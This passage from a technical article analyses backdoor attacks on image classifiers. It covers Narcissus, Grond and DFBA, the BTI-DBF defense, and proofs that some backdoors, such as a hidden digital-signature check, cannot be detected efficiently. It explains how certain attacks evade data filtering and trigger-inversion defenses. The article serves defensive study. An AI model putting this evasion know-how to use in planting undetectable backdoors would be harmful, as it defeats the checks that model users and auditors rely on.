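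The choice of measure matters for Narcissus. Its silhouette score is almost exactly zero, so its poisoned training images do not form a separate group, but at test time its trigger shifts images about as far as WaNet's does. Overlap in the training set can therefore defeat data-filtering defenses without reducing the trigger's effect on other images.

Even a large shift doesn't guarantee that there are separate backdoor features for BTI-DBF to find, because the shift may occur in features that the target class needs. Grond's DSWD is almost identical to WaNet's, but BTI-DBF (U) removed the WaNet backdoor and left Grond's intact. DFBA has the largest shift and also survived. For BTI-DBF, it would be more useful to measure the share of the shift that falls on features the mask leaves out, which researchers who planted the backdoor could calculate easily.

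Defenders may also be able to detect Grond from the weights in another way, without a trigger. Tajalli and colleagues calculated an upper bound on how strongly each channel can amplify a change in its input. On CIFAR-10, the largest value was 6.09 in a clean model, 6.59 in a model backdoored with BadNets and only 3.60 in one backdoored with Grond. Grond suppresses channels that look suspicious, and here it reduced them well below the level of a clean model. Values were also unusually low on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a small ImageNet subset, but not on Tiny-ImageNet, so a defender couldn't rely on this sign.

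The results also don't carry over fully between architectures. The ranking of attacks by the traces they leave in the features was similar for ResNet-18 and VGG16, with a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order. The correlation between ResNet-18 and a vision transformer was only 0.35, partly because some attacks worked poorly on the transformer.

### Can any method separate them in general?

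Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the structure of the training data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs there naturally.

Suppose one person in a face dataset appears in red glasses in many photographs. The person may have worn them, or an attacker may have edited them in. If the images are identical either way, the same training procedure produces the same model. Any test of the dataset or the model must then give the same result whether or not there was an attack.

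Khaddaj and colleagues consider defenders who examine a training set that may contain poisoned images. They assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data and derive a method for finding the poisoned examples, with guarantees that hold under that assumption.

A BTI-DBF defender instead has a trained model and some images known to be clean. The defender can use those images to tell whether the person really wears red glasses or an attacker added them. If the person wears them, the clean photographs will show them, and the mask can mark the feature as benign. Otherwise, the glasses won't appear there, and the feature may remain suspect.

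This helps only if the clean images cover the natural features well. With about one photograph per person, as in the MeGlass test, a natural feature could easily be missing from them and be mistaken for a planted one. The opposite error occurs if the clean images contain the glasses and an attacker uses them as a ready-made trigger. The mask will then protect the feature that the defender wants the model to ignore.

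BTI-DBF therefore adds its own assumption that the trigger changes predictions through features that aren't needed to classify clean images. It also assumes that a small change to an image can activate those features and that gradient descent can find that change. Grond challenges the first assumption, and DFBA challenges the last.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove two results that show a different kind of limit. Both assume that certain computational problems are too hard to solve in practice.

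The first construction works on any classifier, but only against a defender who can query the model without seeing inside it. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that is easy to verify but infeasible to forge without a secret key. An input with a valid signature activates the backdoor. Without the key, a defender can't feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored models disagree. This shows that a backdoor can be entirely separate from the normal task and still be infeasible to find by searching over inputs. The result doesn't directly cover BTI-DBF, whose defender has the weights and might notice the added check.

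The second result covers defenders who can inspect the whole model and its training data. It holds for certain models built on random features, including a simple network with random weights. In these models, the attacker can choose the supposedly random values so that they contain a backdoor, and no efficient test can tell them from honestly sampled ones. If the hardness assumptions hold, this rules out an efficient detector that works for every kind of model. The proof doesn't extend to a ResNet-18 whose layers were all trained in the usual way, so it doesn't show that the backdoors in these experiments are undetectable.
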